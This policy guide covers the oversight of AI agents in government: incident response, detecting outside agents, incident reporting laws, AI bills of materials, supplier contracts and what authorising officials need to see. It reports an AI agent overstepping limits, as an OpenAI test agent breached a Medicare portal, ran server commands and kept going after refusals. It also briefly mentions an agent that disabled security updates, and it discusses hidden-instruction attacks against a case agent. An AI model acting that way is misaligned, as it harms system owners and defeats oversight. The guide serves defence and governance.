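| 6. Notify | The chief information security officer for security agencies, the agency head for ministers and the public | Names, phone numbers, deadlines and draft messages |

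After suspending the agent, staff have to revoke its credentials, because an attacker may have copied them and could keep using them. Staff should copy the evidence before they restore anything, since restoring can overwrite it. They also need to remove the malicious email from the mailbox, or the restored agent could read it and make the same changes again.

Some of these steps overlap. If the agent changed 300 bank accounts at 14:00 and payments go out at 18:00, someone needs to call the payments office before all the logs have been copied.

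Staff may have to do the case agent's work manually for weeks, because the restored version probably has the same weakness that let the attack succeed. At six minutes a letter, the agent's 476 letters a day would take about 48 hours of staff time, or six clerks. If the agency has moved those clerks to other jobs, suspending the agent will delay people's benefits, so managers may hesitate to suspend it.

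The guidance also recommends restricting an agent's permissions automatically when it behaves unexpectedly. In the example above, suspending the agent at every alert would stop it about 1,000 times a day. It would be more practical to hold only the suspicious action and suspend the whole agent automatically only for high-tier alerts. A drone or a pump should switch to its fallback instead of stopping.

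### The Medicare portal breach

In 2026 Services Australia, which operates the public health insurance programme Medicare, had to respond to an OpenAI agent that it had not bought, approved or deployed. The agent was researching public medical spending as part of an internal OpenAI test. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the incident could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

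Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the fullest timeline, which comes from documents that a minister released to parliament on 23 November. Between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June (still 18 June in the United States), the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal where researchers look up aggregate figures. It found a way to run instructions on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file.

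The Medicare web portal refused some of the OpenAI agent's requests, but the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", according to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

OpenAI found the incident when it searched its records after the Hugging Face break-in. Its security team had documented it by 12 August, up to 54 days after the access, and told Services Australia 29 days later. The company attributed the 29-day delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

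OpenAI's email arrived at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, 83 days after the agent got into the portal. It went to a mailbox for security tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later during a daily sweep. They began validating the report after the weekend and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. That evening they told the Australian Signals Directorate and took the portal offline, 88 days after the agent got in. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident on 19 September.

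Early statements about the other websites were too reassuring. When the government announced the breach on 24 September, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the agent's contact with three other government sites appeared "entirely normal". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that, by an October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents accessed data, some of it non-public, in at least five federal and state websites. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the access and its response.

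At the hearing, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that the Medicare breach might have gone undiscovered without the company's email. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, and was spending over US$500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for further incidents.

On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, but it has not published the full report. Albanese had said that investigators would examine why government systems failed to detect the breach, and there is still no public answer. Marles said the report showed that Australia has "really good cybersecurity protections", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), but this is hard to check without the report. GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant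 cyber incident* (2024) reports that an earlier national audit rated Services Australia's arrangements for managing incidents only "partly effective". The agency agreed to ten recommendations, according to the Australian National Audit Office, so its arrangements may have improved since.

### Detecting other people's agents

Services Australia could not suspend this agent or revoke its credentials. It could only close the portal, and only once it knew about the breach. Agencies therefore have to watch for other organisations' agents as well as their own. In October the Australian Signals Directorate's annual threat report listed "the unintended actions of AI agents and model testing" among new threats, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*.

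The agent's test file was a possible clue, because conventional security software can raise an alert when an unexpected file appears on a web server, whether a person or an agent put it there. An agency can test this by creating a harmless file on each of its public servers and timing how long the security team takes to notice. It may be better to shut down old systems that have little monitoring, and the minister responsible for Services Australia has asked the agency to move the portal's data to a newer government site.

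Agencies also need to read warnings from outside quickly. Services Australia's security operations centre worked around the clock, but the mailbox was checked only once a day. An agency could forward mailbox messages straight to its operations centre and give major AI developers a phone number that is answered at all hours.

A developer should send a first notice before it has all the facts. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had learned "it is better to inform even with partial information". The notice needs only a few lines stating which system the agent entered, when, how, and from what network addresses. If OpenAI had sent such a notice on 12 August and Services Australia had taken the same five and a half days to act, the portal would have closed about four weeks sooner.

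Government contracts can require suppliers to give such notice, but OpenAI was not supplying this portal. When a company is not a supplier, a duty to notify has to come from the law.

### Duties to report incidents

Australia is moving towards a duty to report AI incidents. A review recommended that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). That wording is weaker than the headline of The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). The government, which plans legislation in 2027, has gone further than the review and said that a new regulator would penalise companies that don't "rapidly" report cybersecurity incidents. The deadline for reports remains unclear, and companies that report promptly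 may get some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

A very short reporting deadline could swamp the regulator. OpenAI's review covered billions of test and training runs, so a duty to report every suspicious one would produce too many false alarms, as a badly tuned monitor does. A better rule might require a developer to send a brief notice within a day or two of having good reason to believe that its agent entered someone else's system, and a full report later.

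In the United States, long-standing rules require civilian agencies to report an identified security incident to CISA within one hour, and defence contractors to report one to DoD within 72 hours. These rules concern compromised systems and information, so staff may not think to report a harmful decision by an authorised AI agent.

The May 2026 draft in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would cover AI more directly. It would create a DoD programme to report, track, analyse and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities, from development and procurement through to operation. Reporting vulnerabilities would let one office warn others about a flaw in a shared model before it caused harm. Congress had not passed the defence bill by mid-November, and later drafts may have changed the section. The programme would cover only AI systems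 within DoD, so it would not have required OpenAI to notify Australia.

### Cost, privacy and exceptions

Monitoring every action equally would waste a lot of staff time. In the original low-tier example, checking 902 alerts takes about 75 hours a day, which costs about $3,750 at $50 an hour. If the two or so harmful actions found are misfiled letters that cost $20 each to correct, the agency saves less than $40. Checking the high tier costs about $43 and catches five or six actions, any of which might redirect a $1,200 payment. The agency should still log everything because investigators may need the low-tier records later, but it can check most of those records by sampling.

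An agent's logs also record what staff do, such as what each caseworker asked the staff assistant and how many seconds a reviewer spent before approving a payment. Managers could use these records to rank employees, and staff who expect that may avoid the assistant or take their questions to an unapproved tool that keeps no log. But the agency can't simply leave names out, because it may need to identify a caseworker who looked up a neighbour's medical history.

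A reasonable compromise is to replace names with codes in everyday monitoring and let an investigator match codes to names only with a second official's approval. The agency should also record who reads the logs and tell staff in writing whether managers may use them in performance reviews.

DoD allows an AI system to go unmonitored if there is a written justification and a formal exception to policy. This makes sense for some systems, such as a drone that flies without a radio link. Staff can't monitor it live, but it can keep a log for them to read after each flight. There is no comparable reason to leave the case agent unmonitored. DoD also says that adapting its rules does not permit anyone to accept unmanageable risks or skip steps in the framework. An authorising official should therefore expect the justification to name a substitute for monitoring and a date when the exception ends.

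Older systems may be running unmonitored without any exception on file, because DoD's guide doesn't apply retroactively to systems already in operation. But DoD wants organisations to apply the guide in their annual review of controls, so the official can use that review to ask which AI systems are unmonitored.

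## Documenting the architecture and getting the facts from suppliers

An official who uses the annual review to look for unmonitored AI systems needs records of what the agency runs and how the parts connect. Agency staff can write some of these records, but others depend on facts that only a supplier has, such as where a model's training data came from.

### What each record can show

The table lists the main records for the benefits agency's case agent. A model card is the developer's own short description of a model.

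| Record | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary diagram | The agent's server and saved notes are inside the authorisation boundary, and the case database is outside | What crosses the boundary |
| Data-flow diagram | Text from public emails reaches the model, and replies leave through the mail system | Connections the agent could make but normally doesn't |
| Permission table | The agent may propose new bank details for one case at a time, and a person must approve them | Whether the software enforces these limits |
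| AI bill of materials | The model, datasets and software packages, with their versions and producers | What the agent may do with them |
| Model card | The model's intended uses, training and known weaknesses, as its developer sees them | How the model behaves with this agency's letters and tools |
| Test report | 5% of the hidden instructions in a fixed test succeeded | Attacks nobody tried, and any later version |

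Comparing the records can expose problems that no single record shows. Suppose the data-flow diagram shows replies going only to claimants, but the permission table lists a tool that can email any file to any address. Either the diagram is out of date or the agent has a tool it doesn't need.

Staff should export the permission table from the system that enforces the permissions, because a table typed from memory shows only what the person typing it thinks the agent can do.

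### An AI bill of materials, field by field

The AI bill of materials grew out of the software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program. The current American standard is CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which replaced a 2025 draft in July. Nine of its 17 fields describe the record itself, and the other eight describe each component: its producer, name, version, identifiers, licence, hash, hashing method, and the components it depends on.

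If researchers find a flaw in a package that opens email attachments, the agency can search its records and find within minutes which systems contain that package. A system whose component list omits the package should be safe from the flaw, but only if the list is complete. CISA therefore wants the list to include components of components.

CISA added no fields for AI. The cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries outlined some in G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) followed with a voluntary list of 50 fields in seven groups:

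| Group | Fields | A question they help answer |
|---|---|---|
| Record (10) | Author, version, format, format version, signature, tool, tool version, stage of development, time of last change, links between components | Who made this list, and when? |
| System (9) | Name, components, producer, version, time of last update, data flow, data usage, inputs and outputs, intended application | Does the supplier reuse claimants' emails? |
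| Models (13) | Name, identifier, version, time of last update, producer, description, hash, hash method, properties such as size, inputs and outputs, training methods, licence, links to documents | Is this the model the agency tested? |
| Datasets (10) | Name, description, content, identifier, hash, provenance, statistics, sensitivity, related software and datasets, licence | Could strangers have written the training data? |
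| Infrastructure (2) | Supporting software, link to a hardware list | Does a new flaw affect the servers? |
| Security (4) | Controls, certifications, link to the producer's security contact, link to known vulnerabilities | Whom should staff call about a flaw? |
| Performance (2) | Security test results, operational figures such as uptime | How well does the model resist attack? |

The model description should include the model's lineage, meaning any earlier model its developer started from. If that earlier model had a backdoor, the new one may have it too. Dataset provenance covers who collected the data and how they collected, cleaned and labelled it.

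The working group allows a web link in several fields, including training methods and data usage. This saves effort, but a supplier can edit the linked page without changing the record. The agency should save a copy of the page when it accepts the record.

A shortened record for the case agent might look like this, with invented names and details:

```
RECORD          benefits agency AI team, version 12, CycloneDX 1.7
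                made after build, 3 November 2026, signed
SYSTEM          case agent 4.2
  components    model, instructions v31, mail reader, database connector,
                saved notes
  data flow     mailbox -> agent -> case database and mail system
  data usage    emails logged by the agency; none used for training
MODEL           Harbour-13B, version 2.1, from Harbour Labs
  weights hash  SHA-256, 7c1e...
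  lineage       fine-tuned from Harbour-13B-base
  licence       open weights
DATASETS        web pages: list of sites WITHHELD by producer
                licensed books: titles WITHHELD by producer
                personal data in either: UNKNOWN
INFRASTRUCTURE  214 software packages (separate list); 2 servers
SECURITY        one-case credentials; output filter
PERFORMANCE     5% of hidden instructions succeeded (fixed test)
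```

The words "withheld" and "unknown" follow CISA's rule that an author who leaves something out should state whether they don't know it or won't disclose it. In this example, the agency could press Harbour Labs for the list of websites, but asking about personal data might not produce an answer if the developer never checked.

This record does not show that the agent can propose new bank details. The G7 group considered a field for an AI system's autonomy, which it thought could help in judging the damage from a compromise. It decided against a separate field, partly because countries may deal with autonomy in other ways, such as safety rules. An agency that relied on the bill of materials alone could therefore have identical model entries for the harmless letter sorter and the case agent.

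### Generating, signing and checking the record

A software tool can produce much of the record while engineers build the system, by listing each package and computing its hash. People have to enter facts that no scan can find, such as the intended use and where the data came from. The two widely used formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, let other programs read the result. In CycloneDX, the start of the model's entry would be:

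```
{ "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "Harbour-13B",
  "version": "2.1",
  "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "7c1e..." }] }
```

The author then signs the record with a private cryptographic key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed it and that nobody has altered it since. The signature doesn't guarantee that the record is accurate, so a signed list can still be missing packages the author forgot.

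An assessor can check the record by recalculating the hash of the weights on the running server and scanning the software installed there. If the scan finds 217 packages and the record lists 214, someone has to explain the three extra packages. The assessor can also compare a week of network connections with the data-flow diagram.

Records go out of date quickly. If each of 214 packages has a new version every six months on average, the system could receive 428 updates a year, more than one a day. CISA wants a new record for every software version, which is practical if the tool that builds the system also writes the record. If an agency commissions a bill of materials once a year, each one will probably be inaccurate within a week.

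Some important changes don't create a new software version. A database administrator could, in two minutes, widen the agent's access from one case to every case, and the bill of materials would still be correct. The agency could catch such a change by exporting the permission table every night and sending any changes to the system owner.

### Why agencies often lack these facts

Checking is much harder when a supplier hosts the model. The agency sends text to the supplier's service and gets text back, so it can't hash the weights or scan the server. CISA acknowledges that cloud software changes so often that sending a record for every change could overwhelm both sides. It suggests that suppliers could offer snapshots through an interface instead.

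The supplier may also change the model. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen and colleagues put the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-4, a hosted OpenAI model. Its accuracy at telling prime numbers from other numbers fell from 84% to 51%, while it got better at questions that needed several steps of reasoning. Suppliers now commonly let customers choose a fixed version, but they eventually retire each version.

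An agency can look for unannounced changes to a supplier's model by sending it the same 500 test letters every night. If the model usually handles 94% correctly, a drop to 90% one night is unlikely to be chance, but a drop to 93% would mean little. The test would miss a new fault that affects one letter in 5,000.

Many models reach agencies inside other products. For example, a supplier of case-management software might add a summary button in a routine update, using a model that another company built and a third company hosts. The agency has a contract only with the software supplier, and its staff may not realise they have started using a language model.

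Agencies' own inventories have been unreliable too. The Government Accountability Office reported in December 2023 that 20 US agencies had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI, and that 15 of the inventories contained incomplete or inaccurate data. In Britain, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found that departments had published only 33 records under the government's algorithmic transparency standard by January 2025. Inventories may have improved since these figures were published, but an agency can make little use of a supplier's documents if it doesn't know it has the supplier's model.

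### How much developers disclose

The best measurements of disclosure come from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored 13 developers of large general-purpose models on 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the developer publishes a change log. The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

The average was 17 points higher in 2024, at 58, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because 55 of the 100 questions were new and the researchers made others stricter. Some companies did disclose less than before. In 2024, for instance, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

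Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave six of the 13 companies it scored, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI, no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and design. Five companies scored 3 or less out of 34 on the data, computing and other resources behind their models. A bill of materials for one of those five companies' models would have "withheld" in many of the fields that bear on data poisoning.

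Publishing the weights doesn't solve this. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba released weights that anyone could download, yet averaged only 30 points. An agency that runs such a model can confirm exactly which file it has and still know very little about how the developer made it.

Test reports have a similar gap. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model may do well on a published test partly because the answers were in its training data, so the agency's private test letters may be better evidence than the supplier's scores.

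The index has limits as a guide for buyers because it covers models that were current in May 2025 and measures what companies tell the public. A government customer may learn more under a confidentiality agreement if the contract requires disclosure.

### Contract terms that respond

Suppose the benefits agency replaced its own copy of the model with a hosted one. The contract could include terms like these:

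| Term | Possible requirement | How the agency could check |
|---|---|---|
| Components and data origin | A bill of materials for every version, marking each gap "withheld" or "unknown" | Ask the supplier to justify each "withheld" entry |
| Notice of model changes | 30 days' notice, with the old version available for 60 days | Send the 500 test letters nightly |
| Test access | A separate copy, with the same filters, that the agency's testers may attack | Run an adaptive test before launch and after each change |
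| Audit rights | Yearly access to records of who has seen claimants' data | Trace 20 requests through the supplier's logs |
| Incident notice | A first notice within 24 hours of good reason to suspect an incident, even if facts are missing | Hold a joint exercise outside office hours |
| Exit | Return of logs, saved notes and any fine-tuned weights the agency has paid for, then proof of deletion | Load an export into another system before renewing |

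The contract has to define what counts as a "change" to the model, or the supplier may include only new weights. A supplier can also alter the model's behaviour by rewriting its standing instructions, adjusting a filter, or storing the weights at lower precision to save money. Urgent security fixes need an exception that lets the supplier make the change first and explain it within a day.

Notice is useful only if the agency retests during the notice period. There may be little time for this in defence, where the department wants new commercial models in use within 30 days of release.

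Agencies that can test a system also need a pass mark. Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) recommends that defence and intelligence agencies compare test results with failure rates they set in advance. Otherwise, an agency that has already paid for a system may be tempted to accept whatever failure rate it finds.

### What purchasing rules require

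The National Security Agency and its partners recommend several of these terms. According to TechInformed, their guidance on AI supply chains advises organisations to require an AI bill of materials, or equivalent documents, from suppliers. They also suggest contract terms, including audit rights, continuity of service and limits on training with customers' data. The guidance is only advice, as are the CISA and G7 lists.

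US civilian agencies have some binding purchasing rules. The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-22, from April 2025, covers continued testing, protection against dependence on one supplier, and notice before a supplier adds new AI features. It also bars suppliers from training public or commercial models on an agency's non-public data without explicit consent. A December 2025 memorandum, M-26-04, directs agencies that buy language models to obtain basic documents, including a model, system or data card. Neither memorandum requires an AI bill of materials.

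The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that many agencies buy through, published the first draft of a more detailed proposed clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March. The draft would have required contractors to identify any AI system they used to carry out a contract, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) reports that it also covered how changes would be managed and would have overridden suppliers' commercial terms.

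GSA issued a narrower version on 17 June. According to PilieroMazza (2026), it applies only when a language model processes government data and exempts some AI embedded in other products, though its duties on covered contractors are more detailed. The exemption spares suppliers of ordinary office software a lot of paperwork, but agencies are also most likely to overlook embedded models. The clause was still a proposal on 3 August, when the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a suppliers' association, filed its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026).

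Section 1513 requires DoD to amend its purchasing regulation, or take similar action, so that AI contractors follow the department's future security framework. Congress did not list a bill of materials, notice of model changes or audit rights among the requirements. DoD could add them, since the framework must cover supply chains and incident reporting. It could also draw on the section's broad definition of covered technology, which resembles the outline of a bill of materials.

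Golden Dome, the planned US missile defence programme, has moved sooner. Companies that want to work on it will need bills of materials that document components throughout the supply chain, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Software Bill of Materials Guidance for Government Contractors* (2025). The June 2026 presidential memorandum requires suppliers to get approval before they modify AI that troops depend on. This is stronger than a right to notice, but it doesn't give the agency the facts it needs to decide whether to approve a change.

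The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include a software bill of materials in their technical documentation. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) contrasts the voluntary G7 list with parallel duties in the AI Act that will be binding once they take effect. Public buyers in the EU can use voluntary model clauses for AI contracts, and Australia's Digital Transformation Agency also publishes model clauses. British procurement guidance suggests asking bidders whether they use AI.

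### Suppliers' objections

Suppliers object to the cost of these duties, partly because different customers ask for different things. If 50 agencies each send a supplier their own questionnaire, and each takes 40 hours to answer, the supplier spends 2,000 hours on them. A standard record that every agency accepts would avoid most of that work. The transparency index gives a rough idea of the effort for a large developer. Companies had four weeks to answer 100 questions and could request up to two more weeks, and one declined because its team was too busy.

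Secrecy is a more serious objection, because a competitor could learn from a detailed list of training data and an attacker could search a component list for weak points. But CISA allows suppliers to restrict who sees a record, and to withhold some entries if they mark them. An agency can also confirm a model's version from a hash, which doesn't reveal the weights.

GSA's June draft exempts trade secrets from its documentation requirements, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Some exemption is reasonable, but if suppliers alone decide what counts as a trade secret, they could withhold almost anything. An independent assessor, bound by confidentiality, could examine disputed entries and tell the agency whether they matter for security.

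A small firm with, say, 12 employees that builds a benefits tool on a large developer's model can't force that developer to reveal its training data, but it may still have to sign the government's clause. The fairest solution is to let the firm pass along the developer's record and take responsibility only for what it added or changed. Section 1513 suggests a similar approach, since its rules should match the work each contractor does.

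Some of the evidence also weakens the claim that business customers don't need this information, which one company gave as its reason for declining to take part in the index. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, and two of them are much smaller than Google or Amazon. Asking repeatedly also seems to help. After the researchers sent companies their first scores and discussed them, the average score rose by almost 10 points.

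The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) treats demand from buyers as one way to spread the use of AI bills of materials, alongside supply from developers. A single benefits office has little bargaining power over a large developer, but many agencies would have more if they put the requirement in a shared contract. If the developer still refuses, the agency can choose another model or give this one fewer permissions. A model of unknown origin might be acceptable for sorting letters that a clerk will read anyway, but not for changing bank details.

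## How much of the architecture leadership should see

How much of the architecture the authorising official should see depends on what the official has to decide. At the benefits agency, the official has to decide whether a model of unknown origin may change bank details. The official will probably never read the model's documentation in full and may have one afternoon to review the whole system.

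Leaders decide whether to accept an AI system's risk, pay for changes, or halt it, and whether to notify others when something goes wrong. A fact about the architecture deserves their attention if it could change one of these decisions.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the case agent's limit of one case per letter is documented but not enforced, so the agent can edit every case. Hidden instructions succeed 0.5 times a month, and nobody reviews the changes. A success costs $2,400 if the limit works and up to $360,000 if it doesn't.

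```
10% × 0.5 a month × ($360,000 - $2,400) = $17,880 a month
```

If the official would refuse to sign without a working limit, an hour checking that the limit works could avoid an expected loss of up to $17,880 a month. Knowing the number of processing layers in the model is of no use to the official because it wouldn't change any of their decisions.

### What a defence official signs

The tailoring guide that DoD issued in July 2025 describes how evidence about a model reaches the person who signs. The work runs along two tracks that join shortly before the decision:

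1. The system's team takes the infrastructure layer through the seven steps of the Risk Management Framework.
2. Meanwhile, the model's team puts the model through "Assess Only", a shorter procedure for technology that sits inside a larger system.
3. The team adds its evidence to the infrastructure layer's file. This covers where the model came from, how its developer trained it, and the results of scans and security tests.
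4. A security control assessor reviews the combined file.
5. The authorising official decides whether the system may run.

The model does not need its own authorisation, so the authorising official signs once for the whole system. DoD wants openness about how a model is developed and trained so that officials can understand its capabilities, its risks and what the team has done to harden it. Developers should also agree with the official on what a model must demonstrate before it moves to the next stage.

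The official would most want to know what an agent's model can do through its tools, but DoD's list of evidence about the model doesn't include that. An assessor would have to look for it among the access controls for the surrounding system.

An agent's standing instructions are also easy to overlook. DoD describes a model as an algorithm and a data set, so the instructions don't clearly belong to either the model or the infrastructure layer. An engineer could rewrite them and change how the agent treats every letter, while the model's team and the server team each assumed the other was tracking such changes.

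### Swapping the model in an approved system

Under DoD's guide, adding a model to an approved system typically needs no new authorisation unless the risk has changed. The authorising official has the final say on whether one is needed, but can only rule on changes that somebody reports, and a team that sees no new risk has little reason to report the change.

Software updates in general have the same problem. Carroll (2026) notes in *Outpaced*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that teams may have to resubmit "significant" changes but that nobody has defined the word precisely. In her hypothetical case, a programme manager can either release an update and ask forgiveness later, or leave users without urgent fixes for months while the official's staff catch up.

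An authorisation can last up to three years. If a supplier releases a new version every two months and the agency adopts each one, a single signature could cover 17 replacement models that the official has never considered.

Suppose the benefits agency replaces version 2.1 of its invented model, Harbour-13B, with version 2.2. The boundary diagram and permission table stay the same, and the scan finds no malicious code. The bill of materials has a new version number, a new hash and perhaps a line saying that the model accepts images. Behind those small differences, the agent's behaviour could change a good deal:

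- The old model read only text. The new one also reads photographs, so an attacker can hide instructions in a picture.
- Hidden instructions now work 15% of the time instead of 5%, which raises the expected number of successes from 0.5 to 1.5 a month.
- Overall accuracy rises from 94% to 95%, but errors on handwritten letters double.
- The old model stopped when a letter had no case number. The new one guesses.

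A small test could miss the increase in successful attacks. If a tester tries 20 hidden instructions on the new model, there is about an 18% chance that at most one will work, and the old model's average is one. With 200 attempts on each model, the expected number of successes is 10 for the old model and 30 for the new one, so the increase would be hard to miss.

The agency could define what counts as significant in the authorisation. The team could swap models without asking as long as the new one read the same kinds of input, used the same tools, and stayed within agreed limits in an adaptive attack test and on each type of letter. If a new model failed any of these conditions, the old one would stay in place until the official decided. Most upgrades would then go through quickly, and the official would review only the significant ones.

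### What later defence reforms change

In September 2025 the Department of War, as the administration now calls DoD, announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, a five-phase replacement for the old framework. Once a system goes into use, automated monitoring and real-time dashboards are meant to give everyone responsible a nearly current picture of the risk. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said in 2026 that the overhaul was under way, according to GovCIO's *Pentagon CIO Says RMF, ATO Reforms Underway*. Ryan McArthur, an official in her office, described the need for up-to-date information on 2 December. "I can't make decisions on three-month-old Excel sheets," he said, as quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Seeks to Modernize IT Beyond Network Consolidation*.

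An official can see on a dashboard within seconds that a server lacks a security patch or that a model's hash has changed. The dashboard will show that the new model follows hidden instructions three times more often than the old one did only if someone tests for this and feeds in the result.

The construct also relies on continuous authorisation. An Air Force software unit used this method in 2018 to get its process for building and testing software approved, so that it could release updates without a new signature each time. Carroll finds that this made updates much faster for programmes that already had an initial approval. For an AI system, it would shift the official's attention from the current model to the tests that every future model must pass, and an official who approved weak tests would in effect be approving any model that passed them.

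None of this seems to change the guide's rule on adding models. The announcement of the construct doesn't mention AI models, and DoD's instruction on AI-assisted software, in force since September 2026, still relies on the guide. MeriTalk reports that the instruction requires teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software, and to include that record in the software's evidence package. DoD also requires authorisation and monitoring for the automated pipelines that build and release software, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*. These rules give assessors better records to check, although the record of models covers AI that helps to write software, not the model inside a deployed agent.

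Officials are also under more pressure to decide quickly. In section 1521 of the fiscal year 2026 defence act, Congress called for department-wide deadlines for authorisations, written justifications for delays, and a way to appeal against them. Carroll considers this the first reform to hold officials accountable for delay as well as for breaches. Hegseth's January memorandum goes further by treating obstacles to authorisation as "blockers" and setting up a monthly board that can waive requirements not set by statute, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Hegseth said in a speech that the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks" (official account in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*). His memorandum also calls for rapid reciprocity, meaning that one official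 relies on another's authorisation, as GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports.

The tailoring guide isn't a statute, so the board could presumably waive a model's assessment. An official who asks for one more diagram may also have to explain the delay in writing. Both are reasons to agree on what the official needs to see well before the system is ready for a signature.

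### Five layers of visibility

Facts about a system's architecture vary widely in their value to a leader. The table divides them into five layers and gives one hypothetical discovery about the case agent for each.

| Layer | Discovery | Accept the risk? | Fund | Halt | Notify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary and connections | The agent's server can reach the payments system | Not until staff remove the link | A separate server | Cut the link, keep the agent | The payments office, after a break-in |
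| Components and suppliers | The case-management software uses the same model | Only after weighing both systems together | Tests of a second model | Stop both if the model has a serious flaw | Other agencies that use the model |
| Permissions | The agent can change every case | Not without a limit | A service that checks each request | Suspend the agent at once | No change unless someone has misused the access |
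| Data flows | A contractor keeps copies of emails for 90 days | Only with earlier deletion | Storage on the agency's own servers | Stop sending emails to the contractor | Claimants, if the contractor has a breach |
| Weights and training details | Staff fine-tuned the model on case files | Only if staff protect the weights like case files | Retraining without the files | Withdraw access keys if a copy leaks | Claimants whose details are at risk |

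Permissions are the biggest factor in how much damage one mistake can do, and they are easy to explain. For example, no technical knowledge is needed to understand "The agent can propose new bank details for one case at a time, and a person must approve them."

Leaders need to know which systems are connected to the AI system and what would stop working if staff cut each link, but they don't need the network addresses. DoD requires a written agreement for connections to systems outside the boundary, partly so that the people defending those systems don't mistake the AI system's activity for an intruder's. Leaders can check that the agreement exists without reading its technical annexes.

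Information about components is most useful to someone who can see many systems at once. If 12 of an agency's 30 AI systems use the same model, a serious flaw in that model could force the chief information officer to stop all 12 in one day. Each authorising official might have accepted the risk of one system stopping without knowing that the other 11 used the same model.

Leaders need to know whose text can reach the model and where its outputs can go. A full data-flow diagram for a large agency might have 200 arrows, but a leader mainly needs the few that show data coming in from the public or leaving the agency.

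A model's weights and training details rarely change a leader's decision. However, a leader needs to know about exceptions, such as training on private records or on data from unknown sources.

### Why leaders might need to see more

An official who signs without knowing what a system can do hasn't really accepted its risk. An official would probably have approved the agent that disabled security updates to keep a system running if the brief had said only that it "maximises availability". If the brief had also said that the agent's account could switch off updates, the official might have asked why it needed that permission.

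Wider visibility also makes it harder to shift blame. Carroll describes programme managers who attribute delays to authorising officials, officials who point to contractors' incomplete documents, and contractors who point to changing requirements. After a failure, a model's supplier could blame others and be blamed in the same way. It would help an investigator to have a record that the official knew the agent could propose bank changes and approved the agent on condition that a person reviewed each change. The investigator could then more easily tell whether the decision was bad or staff failed to carry out a good one.

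Leaders lose time in an emergency if they have to learn the architecture before they can act. Suppose payments go out at 18:00, and staff discover at 17:15 that the case agent has stored false bank details. If the head of benefits takes 30 minutes to find out which payments the agent could have affected, only 15 minutes remain to hold them.

Leaders who understand the main connections depend less on a supplier's advice. A supplier may warn that replacing its model would mean rebuilding the whole system. That warning is less convincing if the chief information officer knows that the agent reaches the model through a standard connection that three competitors also support.

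### Why they might need to see less

Each additional reader could lose a document or have it stolen. If each reader has an independent 0.5% chance of leaking a diagram in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 22% with 50 readers and about 2.5% with five. A collection of documents on many systems is also a more attractive target than a single file.

Leaders have very little time to review each system. Carroll reports that authorising officials are often generals or civilians of similar rank, and that one may be responsible for hundreds of systems with a handful of staff. An official who spends one day a week, or 360 hours a year, on authorisations for 300 systems would have 72 minutes a year for each. Spending 60 of those minutes on a diagram of the model's training process would leave 12 for its permissions and test results.

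Many leaders also lack the training to judge what they read. In 2024 David McKeown, then DoD's chief information security officer, told Federal News Network that a lack of education and understanding was a major reason the department was slow to adopt AI. He also described its first set of AI controls as "a little bit more vague" than usual.

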